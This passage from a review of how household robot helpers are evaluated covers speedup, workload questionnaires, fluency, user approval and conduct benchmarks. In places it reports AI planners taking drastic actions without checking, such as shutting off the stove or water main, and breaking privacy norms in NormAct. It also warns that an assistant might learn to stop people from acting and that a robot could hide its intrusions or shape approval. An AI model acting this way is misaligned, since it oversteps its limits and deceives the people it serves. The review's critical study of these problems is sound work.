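The closest is a simulated test by Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*. They ran PARTNR tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. These models are also old now. With object locations hidden, the average step counts were:

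| Model | One planner for both agents | Separate planners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,036 | 5,375 |
| o3-mini | 2,815 | 4,977 |

Both models still needed far more steps under separate control. The averages are imprecise because step counts varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 4,105 steps for GPT-4o with separate planners. Each model ran for ten hours, so slower models completed fewer episodes. The study didn't include a single agent working alone, so it can't show whether a helper saved any steps.

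Li and colleagues attribute o3-mini's higher step counts to its slow decisions. That explanation doesn't fit the results with separate planners, where o3-mini took fewer steps than GPT-4o. It is also hard to reconcile with the simulated tests by Chang and colleagues, where thinking time seems to have had little effect on step counts. The 8B and 70B helpers took 3,229 and 3,295 steps on the validation set, although one planned 8.6 times faster than the other.

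Other recent studies involve people but don't measure whether a helper speeds them up. In *COOPERA* (2025), a study of robots that assist someone over a longer period, eight people judged 32 episodes of help afterwards. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares how well AI agents do tasks such as coding and research with and without a person involved. Most of the capable agents did better with a person. This shows how much the person helps the agent, but the person might have done even better alone.

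A helper built on a newer model could make much better plans than Llama 3.1 and still act on them too late. In the video test by Yang and colleagues, the large commercial models took longer to start responding than the 70B helper took to make a decision, and that helper already seemed too slow for real people.

### What does a simulated partner get wrong about harm?

In PARTNR, Chang and colleagues tested the same two helpers with a simulated person and with real people, so the results can be compared directly. Each speedup below is measured against the matching solo result, which for the simulated pairs is a language model working alone.

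| Helper and task set | Simulated partner | Real person |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, validation | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| 8B, validation | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| 70B, test | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| 8B, test | −0.24 | +0.16 |

The simulated partner overstated the harm in three of the four cases. In one of them, the 8B helper on the test set, it showed harm where the helper had helped real people. It slightly understated the harm for the 70B helper on the validation set.

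Much of the error comes from the solo baseline. On the test set, the simulated and real pairs took almost the same number of steps with the 8B helper, 3,461 and 3,403. But the language model working alone took only 2,632 steps, whereas people took 3,938. The model could call ready-made skills to walk to an object and pick it up, while people had to steer a character with a keyboard, so a helper had more steps to save them.

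A simulated partner can also exaggerate a helper's harm by adapting badly, as the program in Watch-And-Help did with the random-goal helper. In PARTNR, people had higher success rates than the simulated partner, and Chang and colleagues think this is because people could recover from the robot's mistakes. Part of the difference must come from people being allowed repeated attempts.

Other features of simulated partners make helpers look better than they are. The program that plays Alice replans almost instantly. It isn't distracted when Bob moves something, and it doesn't need time to work out what he is doing. In the GOMA study, the simulated person kept using an assistant's messages after real people would have started to ignore them.

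Simulated partners may also be too easy to help if they search badly. In another part of the Watch-And-Help study, eight people watched recordings of chores and rated how human the character's behaviour was from 1 to 5. Characters controlled by people averaged 3.72 and those controlled by the program averaged 3.38, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Some viewers noticed that the program occasionally searched rooms in a strange order, while people avoided unlikely places and went back and forth less. A helper that opens cabinets or reports where things are will save more steps for someone who would otherwise look in the wrong rooms.

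These errors matter less when a researcher only wants to rank helpers that differ greatly. In Watch-And-Help and the NOPA study, the helpers ranked in the same order with real people as with the program, but each study included a helper with a random goal, which should be easy to tell apart from one that guesses the goal well. The two PARTNR helpers took about the same number of steps in simulation, but with real people the 8B helper was much faster on both task sets, probably in part because it made decisions more quickly.

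Developers could make a simulated test more sensitive to this kind of delay by letting the main agent keep working while the helper computes its next action.

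## Does finishing sooner mean less work for the person?

Speedup measures how quickly a person and robot finish a chore together, but the person may care more about how much of the work was left to them. In several experiments, a robot that saved people no time, or even slowed them down, still made the task easier.

### Time, actions and attention

A helper can change how long the chore takes, how many actions the person performs, and how much attention the person must give the robot. The person may have to watch it, wait for it, answer its questions and correct its mistakes. Speedup measures only the time. In these two invented chores, time and the number of actions change in opposite directions.

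| Chore | Seconds | Alice's actions | Times she attends to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laying the table alone | 100 | 60 | – |
| Laying the table with a slow robot | 130 | 25 | 1 |
| Cooking pasta alone | 600 | 50 | – |
| Cooking pasta with a robot that needs watching | 480 | 65 | 12 |

The speedup is −0.23 for the table and +0.25 for the pasta. At the table, the robot carries most of the dishes, so Alice does less than half as much work, but it moves slowly and she has to wait for it to finish. With the pasta, the robot saves two minutes by putting the water on before Alice reaches the kitchen. She would have spent those minutes waiting for the pot if she were alone, but with the robot she answers questions and moves ingredients back to where she needs them.

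In Watch-And-Help, time and actions are hard to separate because the program playing Alice chooses an action at every step, so the step count roughly measures both how long the task takes and how many actions she takes.

*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026) found that help from a real robot made a task slower but physically easier. Eighteen people built a seven-layer tower of toy bricks from memory. One brick for each layer lay on the far side of the table, so a person working alone had to stand up and fetch it. In two other conditions, a small wheeled robot could bring that brick, either on request or unprompted.

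People finished fastest alone, probably because with the robot they had to wait for it to move and respond. But on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the physical demand at 3.2 alone, 1.7 with help on request and 1.6 with unprompted help. The difference from working alone is clear for unprompted help (p = 0.002). For help on request, Arreghini and colleagues report p = 0.06, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.006, so 0.06 is probably a misprint. Only one of the 18 participants liked working alone best.

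In *An experimental refinement of computational models of human-robot teams*, Ma, Ye and colleagues (2020) saw a similar pattern in a mock orbital maintenance job. People rated a robot that could fetch things as a better teammate than one that could only inspect, even when fetching made the whole job slower and left them with less to do.

### Counting what the person does

Counting only the person's steps is a more direct way to score effort. Zhang and colleagues do this in NIABench, their test of help that never interrupts the person.

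In one task, the person washes a tomato, carries it to the counter, fetches a knife and cuts the tomato. If the robot has already brought the knife, the person can skip fetching it. The robot has to choose both a useful action and the right moment for it. The best method narrows the options to 20 robot actions related to what the person is doing, then uses a trained network to score each pairing of an action with a moment in the script.

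| Method | Steps saved | Task success | Chose the help that experts had marked as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4 prompted to reread the question | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |

Timing accounts for a good part of the saving. On the tomato task, the full method saved 29 steps, while a version that chose the action without scoring when to take it saved 19. GPT-4 is an old model, so the table doesn't show how a current one would do.

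Zhang and colleagues list how many steps the robot saves but not how many the person takes when working alone, so a reader can't work out what share of the person's work the robot took over. The tomato script has about six human actions, and the robot probably removes only one of them. If so, the 29 steps saved are a single trip to get the knife, which the simulator breaks down into smaller movements.

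The test also has only seven tasks, and the person in it follows a fixed script. The scripted person benefits from the knife as soon as it is on the counter, but a real person has to notice it and may already be on the way to the drawer. Zhang and colleagues did not measure mental load, though they describe this kind of help as adding none. Their trials with a physical robot were demonstrations, in which it brought a rubbish bin to someone peeling an apple and helped clear a table.

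The score may also be unable to show harm. Zhang and colleagues report the "mean absolute" number of steps saved. Taken literally, that means dropping any minus signs before averaging, so a robot that saved 20 steps on one task and added 10 on another would score 15 instead of 5. "Absolute" more likely means that the saving is given in steps rather than as a percentage. The published figures are all positive, which fits either reading. The doubt matters most for weak helpers such as plain GPT-4, whose reported saving on the bedroom task "sleep" was only three steps.

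A failed attempt can also look like a saving. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), a study of robots that ask people for help, cautions that less time or fewer actions can reflect early failure. NIABench averages the savings over all test episodes, including failed ones, and plain GPT-4 failed 29% of the time on the "sleep" task. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for the scripted person alone, so it isn't clear how many of these failures the robot caused.

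In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) counted the actions of both real and simulated people. Their assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. The assistant estimates which type of block belongs at each location, predicts what the person will do next, and searches ahead for useful actions of its own. The table gives the results with a simulated person based on recordings of real players.

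| Assistant | Person's actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

The person's actions fell by 27%, which is close to the share of the house that the assistant built. Correcting the assistant therefore doesn't seem to have required many extra actions.

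Sixteen real people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it in varying order alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

Laidlaw and colleagues counted only placing and breaking blocks. This count includes some of the extra work caused by mistakes, since the person has to break any block the assistant put in the wrong place. It leaves out walking and any time the person spends standing still to see what the assistant is doing.

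### Whose effort should count?

Freedman and Williams point out that if a score counts only the person's effort, and either partner could do the whole chore, the best helper is one that does all of it. They object that a robot built to maximise this score would act like a lackey and encourage the person to be lazy. One solution they suggest is to lower the score when the person does nothing, so that the robot scores best when the two share the work.

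Whether this works depends on the size of the idle charge. Suppose a chore has ten parts, and each takes one step no matter who does it. Each part Alice does adds 1 to her total cost. The table shows that total for different idle charges.

| Charge per idle step | Alice does everything | Equal split | Robot does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
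| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Sharing the work is best only if the penalty for an idle step is more than half the penalty for a working one. If both penalties are 1, Alice's total is the number of steps until the chore is finished, so the score again measures elapsed time. Setting the idle penalty means deciding how much her time matters compared with her effort.

Freedman and Williams have doubts about the penalty for waiting themselves, because a person doing nothing uses time but hardly any energy. Alice loses that time if she has to stay in the kitchen until the robot finishes, but if she can go and read in another room, the free time may be her main reason for owning a robot.

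Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposes a score called robot attention demand, which measures how much of the user's attention goes into instructing the robot. For example, a robot that works by itself for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of instructions takes up a fifth of the person's attention. A penalty for idle time could apply only to those two minutes.

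Some actions aren't a burden. Freedman and Williams describe a delivery driver who likes freeways and dislikes residential streets, and suggest penalizing waiting more than freeway driving but less than residential driving. By the same reasoning, someone who loves cooking would get more help from a robot that washes up than from one that cooks, even if both saved the same number of actions.

Scoring the robot by how much it does itself creates a worse incentive. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding one assistant only for its own actions, because the shared reward was too noisy for it to learn from. They warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might learn to prevent the person from acting so it can act instead. Training a robot to maximise task offloading, the PARTNR score for the robot's share of the work, would create the same problem.

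A robot may also change the workload of people other than the person it helps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, note that families often handle setup and troubleshooting when an older relative has a robot at home. They recommend measuring staff workload, false alarms per day and the time it takes to recover from faults. If a robot saves an older man ten minutes a day but his daughter spends an hour a week repairing it, the family saves ten minutes a week overall, but the daughter is worse off.

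### Asking people how hard it was

Counting actions doesn't show how hard the work felt, so researchers also use questionnaires. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from aerospace research in the 1970s and 1980s. It has six scales:

- Mental demand is how much thinking and attention the task required.
- Physical demand is how much bodily activity it required.
- Temporal demand is how rushed the person felt.
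- Performance is how well the person thinks they did.
- Effort is how hard they had to work to do that well.
- Frustration is how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them first, using the person's judgements about which scales mattered more in that task.

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) measured both time and workload in *Fitts' List Revisited*. In their experiment, 26 people used a tool mounted on a robot arm to remove marks from a screen, a stand-in for polishing a metal surface. The task had two parts, positioning the tool and pressing it down, and either the person or the robot could do each. The table gives median times and workload ratings out of 100, where higher means more demanding.

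| Who did what | Time | Effort | Frustration | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person did both | 110 s | 68.5 | 24 | 60 |
| Person positioned, robot pressed | 113 s | 50.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Robot positioned, person pressed | 109 s | 61 | 66 | 37.5 |
| Robot did both, person supervised | 91 s | 13 | 10 | 28 |

The first three rows would get almost the same speedup score. But people reported less effort when the robot pressed and they steered than when they worked alone. When the robot steered, their frustration more than doubled. Ratings varied widely between people, so the differences in mental demand could be due to chance (p = 0.32).

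In the last row, the robot was fastest and people reported the least effort, even though they had to watch for deliberate errors and stop them with a button. The time saving partly reflects the robot's speed, which Mol and colleagues had set close to the limit of what a person could do. People rated their own usefulness at 9.5 out of 21 as supervisors, compared with 19 when they did everything themselves.

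A robot can also reduce a person's workload when the time for the task is fixed. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) compares steering by remote control with choosing commands for a robot that handles the detailed movements. Both conditions had the same time limit, and average workload was 11.87 with remote control and 9.66 with commands, on a 21-point scale. People still had to watch the group of agents they were guiding and decide when to switch commands, so the robot reduced the work of control more than the work of supervision.

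People can finish a task sooner with almost no change in their overall workload score. In tests of *HORUS* (2025), a mixed-reality interface for managing several mobile robots, people finished about 23% faster with it than with remote control alone. Their average workload was 2.43 out of 5 with the interface and 2.48 without it. Mental demand was higher with the interface (3.1 against 2.5) and frustration was lower (1.6 against 2.5), so the two changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Individual ratings varied enough that either change could be due to chance.

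*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether it makes sense to combine the index's six scales into one number. Averaging them treats a point of frustration as equal to a point of mental demand, and a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5.

The questionnaire also has no standard scale design, and researchers round its answers inconsistently, according to Taylor's *Tipping the Scales*. The studies above used 1-to-5, 21-point and 0-to-100 scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The questionnaire scores 38% on a checklist of good practice for developing questionnaires, according to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025).

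Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, doubt that researchers agree on what they are measuring when they measure mental workload. They cite a review that found 68 definitions of the term. They also tested NASA-TLX alongside a newer questionnaire on a typical computer task. They found little evidence that the two sets of scores agreed with each other or changed when the task got harder, as they should if both questionnaires measure workload.

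People can also misjudge their own performance, which is one of the six scales. A robot can make them feel more accurate while they make more mistakes. In the tower experiment, which used a different questionnaire, people working alone thought they had made 12 errors in total but had made 6. With the robot that helped on request, they thought they had made 6 but had made 10.

The ratings still have some use, especially the individual scales, which are more informative than the average. A large difference on one scale, such as frustration in the polishing task, is hard to dismiss, but a small difference in the average is weak evidence that a robot made someone's work easier.

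### Is idle time a good substitute?

Some researchers measure the rhythm of the work instead of asking about it. Hoffman's four measures of fluency, meaning how smoothly two partners' actions fit together, are the best known. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) defines each as a percentage of total task time:

- Human idle time is the time when the person is inactive.
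- Robot idle time is the time when the robot is inactive.
- Concurrent activity is the time when both are active.
- Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's.

Suppose a chore takes 100 seconds. Alice works for the first 60, and the robot works from second 50 until the end. Human idle time is 40%, robot idle time is 50%, and concurrent activity is 10%. Functional delay is −10% because the robot starts ten seconds before Alice finishes.

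Alice's 40 idle seconds could be a rest, or she could be holding a plate while she waits for the robot to leave the doorway. *MAD-TN* (2019) counts both as idle time but separates breaks between sub-tasks from waiting caused by another part of the job. It also adds a measure called resource delay. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the time between when someone is ready to use something and when it becomes available.

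The evidence that these measures match people's impressions is mixed. According to Weiss and colleagues, Hoffman showed people simulated teamwork and found that their ratings of fluency were related to human idle time and functional delay, but not to the other two measures. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that he found no significant effect of human idle time. Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real person and robot, with about 50 viewers for each measure.

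Most of the ratings didn't change. The strongest effect was that viewers found the team more fluent when both partners were active together 49% of the time rather than 28%. The lack of other effects is weak evidence that there are none, because some of the videos differed only slightly. Human idle time, for example, ranged from 73% to 86%.

People watching a video also do none of the work. In the mock space job, where participants did the work themselves, Ma and colleagues found that more idle time didn't always go with lower workload. Robot idle time and concurrent activity did predict what people thought of the robot. Idle time may therefore help identify delays in a joint task, but it can't replace asking people how hard they worked.

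### What does a question cost?

A robot can avoid mistakes by asking what the person wants, but the person has to stop and answer. Freedman and Williams mention the effort of switching tasks in this way, and suggest that a robot that needs constant spoken commands is likely to be less helpful than one that can infer what to do by watching. In the CoELA tests, messages between two programs saved about as much time as they took, but a program, unlike a person, doesn't lose concentration when interrupted.

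The tower experiment gives some idea of how much effort it takes people to ask a robot for help. When the robot brought bricks only on request, 88% of people asked for at least five. When it brought them unprompted, only one person asked for anything. Completion times didn't differ significantly (p = 0.47), but people found the task slightly easier with unprompted help, rating its ease at 6.8 out of 7 against 6.3. The unprompted robot also pointed out errors, which may explain some of the difference. A human operator secretly controlled the robot throughout, so its timing was probably better than a program's would have been.

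The way people give a robot instructions can also affect their workload. In *GEAR* (2025), people directed a robot during an assembly task either by looking at things or by using a touchscreen. Workload differed significantly between the two methods for the harder of two assemblies (p = 0.035) but not for the easier one (p = 0.13). This fits the idea that a clumsy way of giving instructions adds more work when the person is already busy. But one significant result and one non-significant result don't prove that the difference in workload was larger for the harder assembly.

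When a robot asks for help, the effort required depends on who has to answer. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* found that novices reported higher average workload on all four NASA-TLX scales it compared. A request that the robot's developer finds easy may be hard for a visitor if it uses an unfamiliar name for a part or a place.

None of these experiments compares the same robot with and without its questions, so they can't show how much effort a question adds or saves. A rough calculation suggests that timing matters a great deal. Suppose Alice takes 15 seconds to undo a wrong guess by the robot and 3 seconds to answer a question. If she is between jobs, a question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess is above 3/15, or 20%. If she is in the middle of something and needs another 6 seconds to find her place again, the threshold rises to 9/15, or 60%. When the chance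 of a wrong guess is that high, the robot would probably do better to leave the object alone until she pauses.

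## Would the person have approved of how the task was done?

Suppose Bob helps Alice lay the table on two evenings. She would need 90 steps alone, and both times they finish in 60. On the first evening, Bob fetches the plates and the wine glass from the kitchen and closes the cabinets behind him. On the second, he searches her bedside drawer for the glass, moving her letters aside. He also arranges the place settings, which is the part she enjoys, and leaves a stack of pans on the kitchen floor.

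| | First evening | Second evening |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Yes |
| Speedup | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Reward | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The two evenings must get the same scores, because the formulas use only Alice's solo time, whether the goal predicates held, and at which step. Running more episodes or choosing a better average wouldn't separate them, because the data doesn't include what differed between them.

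Each of Alice's complaints requires different data. A researcher could detect the problem with the pans by comparing the whole home before and after, much as NOPA does when it decides whether to put objects back. The search of the drawer is harder to detect, because the home would look untouched if Bob replaced the letters and shut the drawer. The researcher would need a record of his actions. That record would also show that Bob arranged the place settings, but the researcher would have to know what Alice enjoys to tell that she minded.

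Some newer tests do score actions along the way. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house with a robot, cameras and networked devices, and checks the whole episode against written rules. Four of its 20 tasks begin with the same smoke alarm. The cause may be a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, someone cooking dinner or a faulty sensor. Switching off the stove prevents a fire in the first case but ruins dinner in the third. Checking the cause first takes time, and the overheating pan ignites 170 seconds after the alarm.

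The best of the six AI models tested on HomeLoop scored 61.9%. More than twice as many failed episodes involved a forbidden action as a missed required one. Three of the models, Astra, Gemini and Luna, switched off the stove or the water main before looking through any camera, even when the alarm was harmless. The robot can also override a camera's privacy setting, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. HomeLoop can therefore penalise an intrusion that leaves no trace in the final state, although the designers, not the resident, decide the size of the penalty.

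### Whose approval, and when?

Endorsement is the person's informed approval of both how the helper did the task and the result. To measure it, a researcher must decide when to ask, whom to ask and how much to tell them.

If the researcher asks beforehand, Alice can tell Bob to stay out of her bedroom. But she may not think to mention pans, and she may not know what will annoy her until it happens. Asking during the chore captures her immediate reaction, but it interrupts her. If she objects, Bob changes course, and the researcher scores a different run. Asking afterwards doesn't affect the run, but Alice may be so pleased to have the table ready early that she overlooks how it happened.

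Alice knows best what she wanted, but she may be too polite to say that the robot annoyed her, especially if the person who built it is in the room. Asking her to rank several helpers reduces this problem because she can't put them all first. An outside judge has less reason to be kind and can review hundreds of recordings. But a stranger doesn't know that the letters are private or that Alice likes arranging the table. Outside judges are probably more reliable on matters where most households agree, such as pans on the floor.

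Alice also can't object to a search she doesn't know about, so if she rates Bob without being told, a helper that hides its intrusions scores better than one that leaves the drawer open. A full recording would solve this, but watching it would take about as long as the chore and might lead her to object to things she wouldn't otherwise have cared about. A short list of what Bob opened, moved and left behind is a reasonable compromise, though whoever writes it decides what to include.

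A robot can partly cause a person's approval, even when that approval is informed. If a robot arranges the table every night for a year, Alice may lose interest in doing it herself and sincerely approve of the arrangement. A robot that explains its actions can also describe them flatteringly. Researchers could ask people what they want before the robot arrives and again a few weeks after it leaves. A change in their answers wouldn't prove manipulation, since people also learn what they like by trying it.

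The ratings in Watch-And-Help didn't measure whether the person would have approved of how the task was done. Alice could rate Bob highly for knowing her goal, being helpful and being trustworthy, and still not want him to go into her drawer.

### Do people want control over the help?

One argument for giving a robot more freedom is that directing it takes effort. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of robot: one that knows both the goal and how the person will act, one that knows only the goal, and one that has to work out both. It argues that only the third kind, which helps unprompted, fully frees people from the mental burden of delegating.

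In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested how much of the work of assigning tasks people want to keep. Twenty-four people each worked with a robot and a human assistant to fetch and assemble eight kits of Lego parts. In one trial the participant assigned all the tasks, in another they chose only their own, and in a third the robot assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three.

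People preferred to let the robot assign everything, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like partial control best. Having more authority made people less willing to work with the robot again (p < 0.001) and made the team less fluent (p < 0.02).

The control on offer was not very attractive, though. Participants had to assign 16 pieces of work with pen and paper, which took about five minutes, or about two minutes if they chose only their own work. The experimenters had told them to keep both the planning and the work short. The robot's scheduling program was designed to keep anyone from getting too much work, but it did not account for which jobs people enjoyed. Those preferences matter less for building Lego kits than for cooking a family meal.

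People's approval may also have depended on a cover story. The robot needed 120 seconds to fetch a kit, much longer than most people need, and the experimenters said it was doing an extra check on the parts. They said this in every trial, so it can't account for the preference between trials. But it may have made people more patient with the robot than if they had known it was simply slow.

*Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) studied who controls when a robot helps. Eighteen people prepared trays with a robot that already knew the final arrangement. It helped on request, when it detected that the person was stuck, or whenever it could.

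| | On request | When the person was stuck | Whenever it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's actions, four-object tray | About half | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| Robot's actions, six-object tray | About half | 1.56 | 3.00 |
| People who ranked it first | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| People who ranked it last | 3 | 14 | 1 |

In a separate question, 12 people said they would let the robot take the initiative and six wanted to keep control. But people preferred asking for help to having the robot wait until they were stuck, even though asking left them idle for longer and slowed the task on the larger tray. Freedman and Williams summarise a 2017 paper by Baraglia's group as finding that people wanted the robot to offer help and wanted some say over when it helped.

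Far more people ranked the robot that helped whenever it could first than the one that helped on request, but their ratings of the two on 1-to-7 scales did not differ significantly. People may have been polite in their ratings, or the scales may have been too coarse. Ratings of the interaction seemed to correlate more closely with how much the robot did than with how quickly the pair finished.

People also changed their own behaviour to suit the robot. One participant said they worked more slowly than they would have alone, to give it time to help. A researcher who saw only that person's contented rating would not know they had slowed down.

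These two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Gombolay and colleagues asked who should draw up the plan, while Baraglia and colleagues asked who should decide when the robot moves. Someone can be happy to let a robot make the plan and still want to decide when it acts. In both studies the robot knew the goal, so people risked little by handing over control. Alice risks more if Bob might be wrong about what she wants.

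In the tower-building experiment by Arreghini and colleagues, 67% of the 18 participants preferred unprompted help, close to the share who would let the tray robot take the initiative. In both cases, about a third of people wanted something else. Among the tower-building participants, 78% judged unprompted help the most useful, so at least two people found it most useful but preferred to work another way. A household robot that let its owner choose would serve this third better than one with a single default.

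Whether a robot should wait to be asked or act on its own is harder to decide when it works with a group. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to solve an escape room with a humanoid robot that either waited for someone to address it or joined in on its own. Teams with the waiting robot succeeded somewhat more often (92.86%), but the difference was not conclusive. People who had experience with language models solved the early puzzles faster with the waiting robot, and people's personalities and experience with robots affected how they judged the robot.

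Applying these findings directly to people who depend on a robot because of a disability would be a mistake. Baraglia's participants were 18 to 35 years old, and Gombolay's had an average age of 27. They were putting objects on trays and assembling toys. Someone whom a robot feeds has much more reason to care when the spoon arrives, because it could come in the middle of a sentence or before they have swallowed. But if moving or speaking is tiring, giving a command for every mouthful also takes more effort. Whether they would want to give each command therefore probably depends on the person and even on the meal.

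### Help that nobody needed

A helper can follow every house rule and still do too much. *Smart Help* tries to measure this in simulated kitchens, where the helper has to infer both the main agent's goal and its limitation, such as being unable to lift heavy things or open doors. *Smart Help* cites earlier work in which needing help lowered people's self-esteem and sense of self-sufficiency, and could feel like a violation of personal boundaries.

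It introduces two scores. Helping necessity is the average of this quantity over all episodes:

`(necessary goals the helper completed / all goals the helper completed) × R`

R is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A goal here is one part of the task, such as getting a potato into the microwave, and it is necessary for the helper to complete it only if the main agent can't. Helping rate measures whether the helper acts when it should:

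`helping rate = times the helper helped when needed / times help was needed`

Suppose the main agent can carry the potato but can't open the microwave. One helper opens the door and later also switches the microwave off. Another only opens the door. If both tasks succeed, both helpers have a helping rate of 1, but the first has a helping necessity of 0.5 and the second has 1. A helper that never moved would have a helping rate of zero, so using the two scores together discourages too much help as well as too little.

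In training, the helper earns 20 points for each goal it completes but loses 30 if the main agent could have completed that goal alone, so it loses 10 points overall for unneeded help. It loses 20 if the task is left unfinished. If nothing else changes, unneeded help raises its expected score only when it increases the chance of finishing by more than 50 percentage points. This scoring strongly favors holding back, and the designers chose the numbers rather than people who have received such help.

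| Helper | Success rate | Helping necessity | Helping rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.345 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 22.9 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.488 | 0.455 | 0.496 | 24.4 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.483 | 0.498 | 0.506 | 24.7 |
| Planner given the true goal | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.678 | 16.3 |

The penalty made help more selective and barely reduced success or speed. It worked only because the helper had first trained without it. When training included the penalty from the start, the success rate was just 0.181, perhaps because the helper learned to avoid helping before it had learned how to help.

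However, the published results can't have come from the published formula. R is zero for every failed task, so helping necessity can't exceed the success rate, but it does in three of these five rows. The averages may cover different sets of episodes. The helpers' ranking could still be right, but it isn't clear what a helping necessity of 0.498 means.

The test also excludes the cases where restraint matters most, those in which the main agent could finish alone. These were seven of the 21 combinations of task and ability. The test can therefore measure whether a helper does too much for someone who needs some help, but not whether it holds back when someone needs none.

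A bigger problem is that needing help is different from wanting it. The main agent in *Smart Help* is a program, so nobody could say how the help felt. A person might be able to reach the top shelf but be glad not to, or struggle with a jar and still want to open it. Baraglia's participants gave their lowest ranking to the robot that waited until they were stuck, which is close to the behavior *Smart Help* rewards. They much preferred a robot that did half the work, including parts they could easily have done themselves.

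That result suggests that a score for unneeded help should count the goals the person wanted to complete themselves, not the ones they were able to complete. A researcher could ask the person to list those goals before the chore starts. The result doesn't refute *Smart Help*, because preparing a tray in a laboratory has no bearing on a person's independence, whereas a woman recovering from a stroke may want to make her own coffee precisely because it is difficult.

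### Two tests of conduct

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI models choose acceptable actions when nobody has told them what is acceptable. Both evaluate the planning part of a robot and don't involve a person receiving help.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach an ordinary goal with or without breaking a social rule. In one, a friend asks for help finding a ball, which is in someone else's bedroom. The door is open, but the rule is not to enter without permission. The robot's planner receives a picture and the goal, then returns a list of actions. One check determines whether the robot reached the goal, and another determines whether it broke the rule at any point.

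Without guidance, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the rule in only 24.7%. They reached the goal but broke the rule in 779 of 1,650 trials, almost half. A general reminder, such as one to respect others' privacy, raised rule-following to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The table shows the household tasks most relevant to a helper.

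| Rule | Followed without guidance | Followed when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before taking belongings | 56.0% | 100.0% |
| Turn off the tap | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Stay out of private rooms | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Put shared objects back | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Wash used dishes | 0.0% | 42.7% |

The two rules that the planners never followed unprompted both require extra work after the goal is complete. For example, the plate needs washing only after the hungry person has eaten the bread. The planner decides when the task is over, so it can stop before doing that work. In Watch-And-Help, the episode ends once the goal is complete, so a helper has no chance to tidy up.

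Zhao and colleagues think the planners know the rules but don't notice when they apply. Giving Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a large database raised its rule-following only from 21.6% to 24.5%, while giving it a description of the relevant parts of the scene raised it to 67.1%. The descriptions were supposed to leave the rule out, but the one for the bedroom includes an instruction to consider whether to enter, which nearly reveals the answer. The gap between knowing the rules and noticing when they apply is probably real, but smaller than these figures suggest.

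Following a rule can also make a task harder to complete. When the planners had to ask a stranger for directions, telling them not to interrupt a conversation raised rule-following from 68.7% to 92.7%. But the share of trials in which they both followed the rule and got directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%, which a score for rule-following alone would not have shown.

NormAct's research team set the correct answers by writing a rule for each type of task. Programs check most of the rules, and GPT-4o-mini judges what the planner says in four types of task. A human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring on 238 of 240 outputs. This shows that the scoring applies the team's rules consistently, but not that a particular household would want them. Some families leave the dishes until evening, and a friend who asks someone to find a ball may be happy for them to look in the bedroom. Zhao and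 colleagues say that their norms aren't universal.

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) examines situations where no single rule determines what the robot should do. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 household scenes with 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, the owner has asked the robot to clear a storage area and is now absorbed in a box of mementos. The robot could carry on with the job, wait or ask. In another, a woman is crouching in tears beside water on the hallway floor, and the robot has to choose between drying the floor and comforting her.

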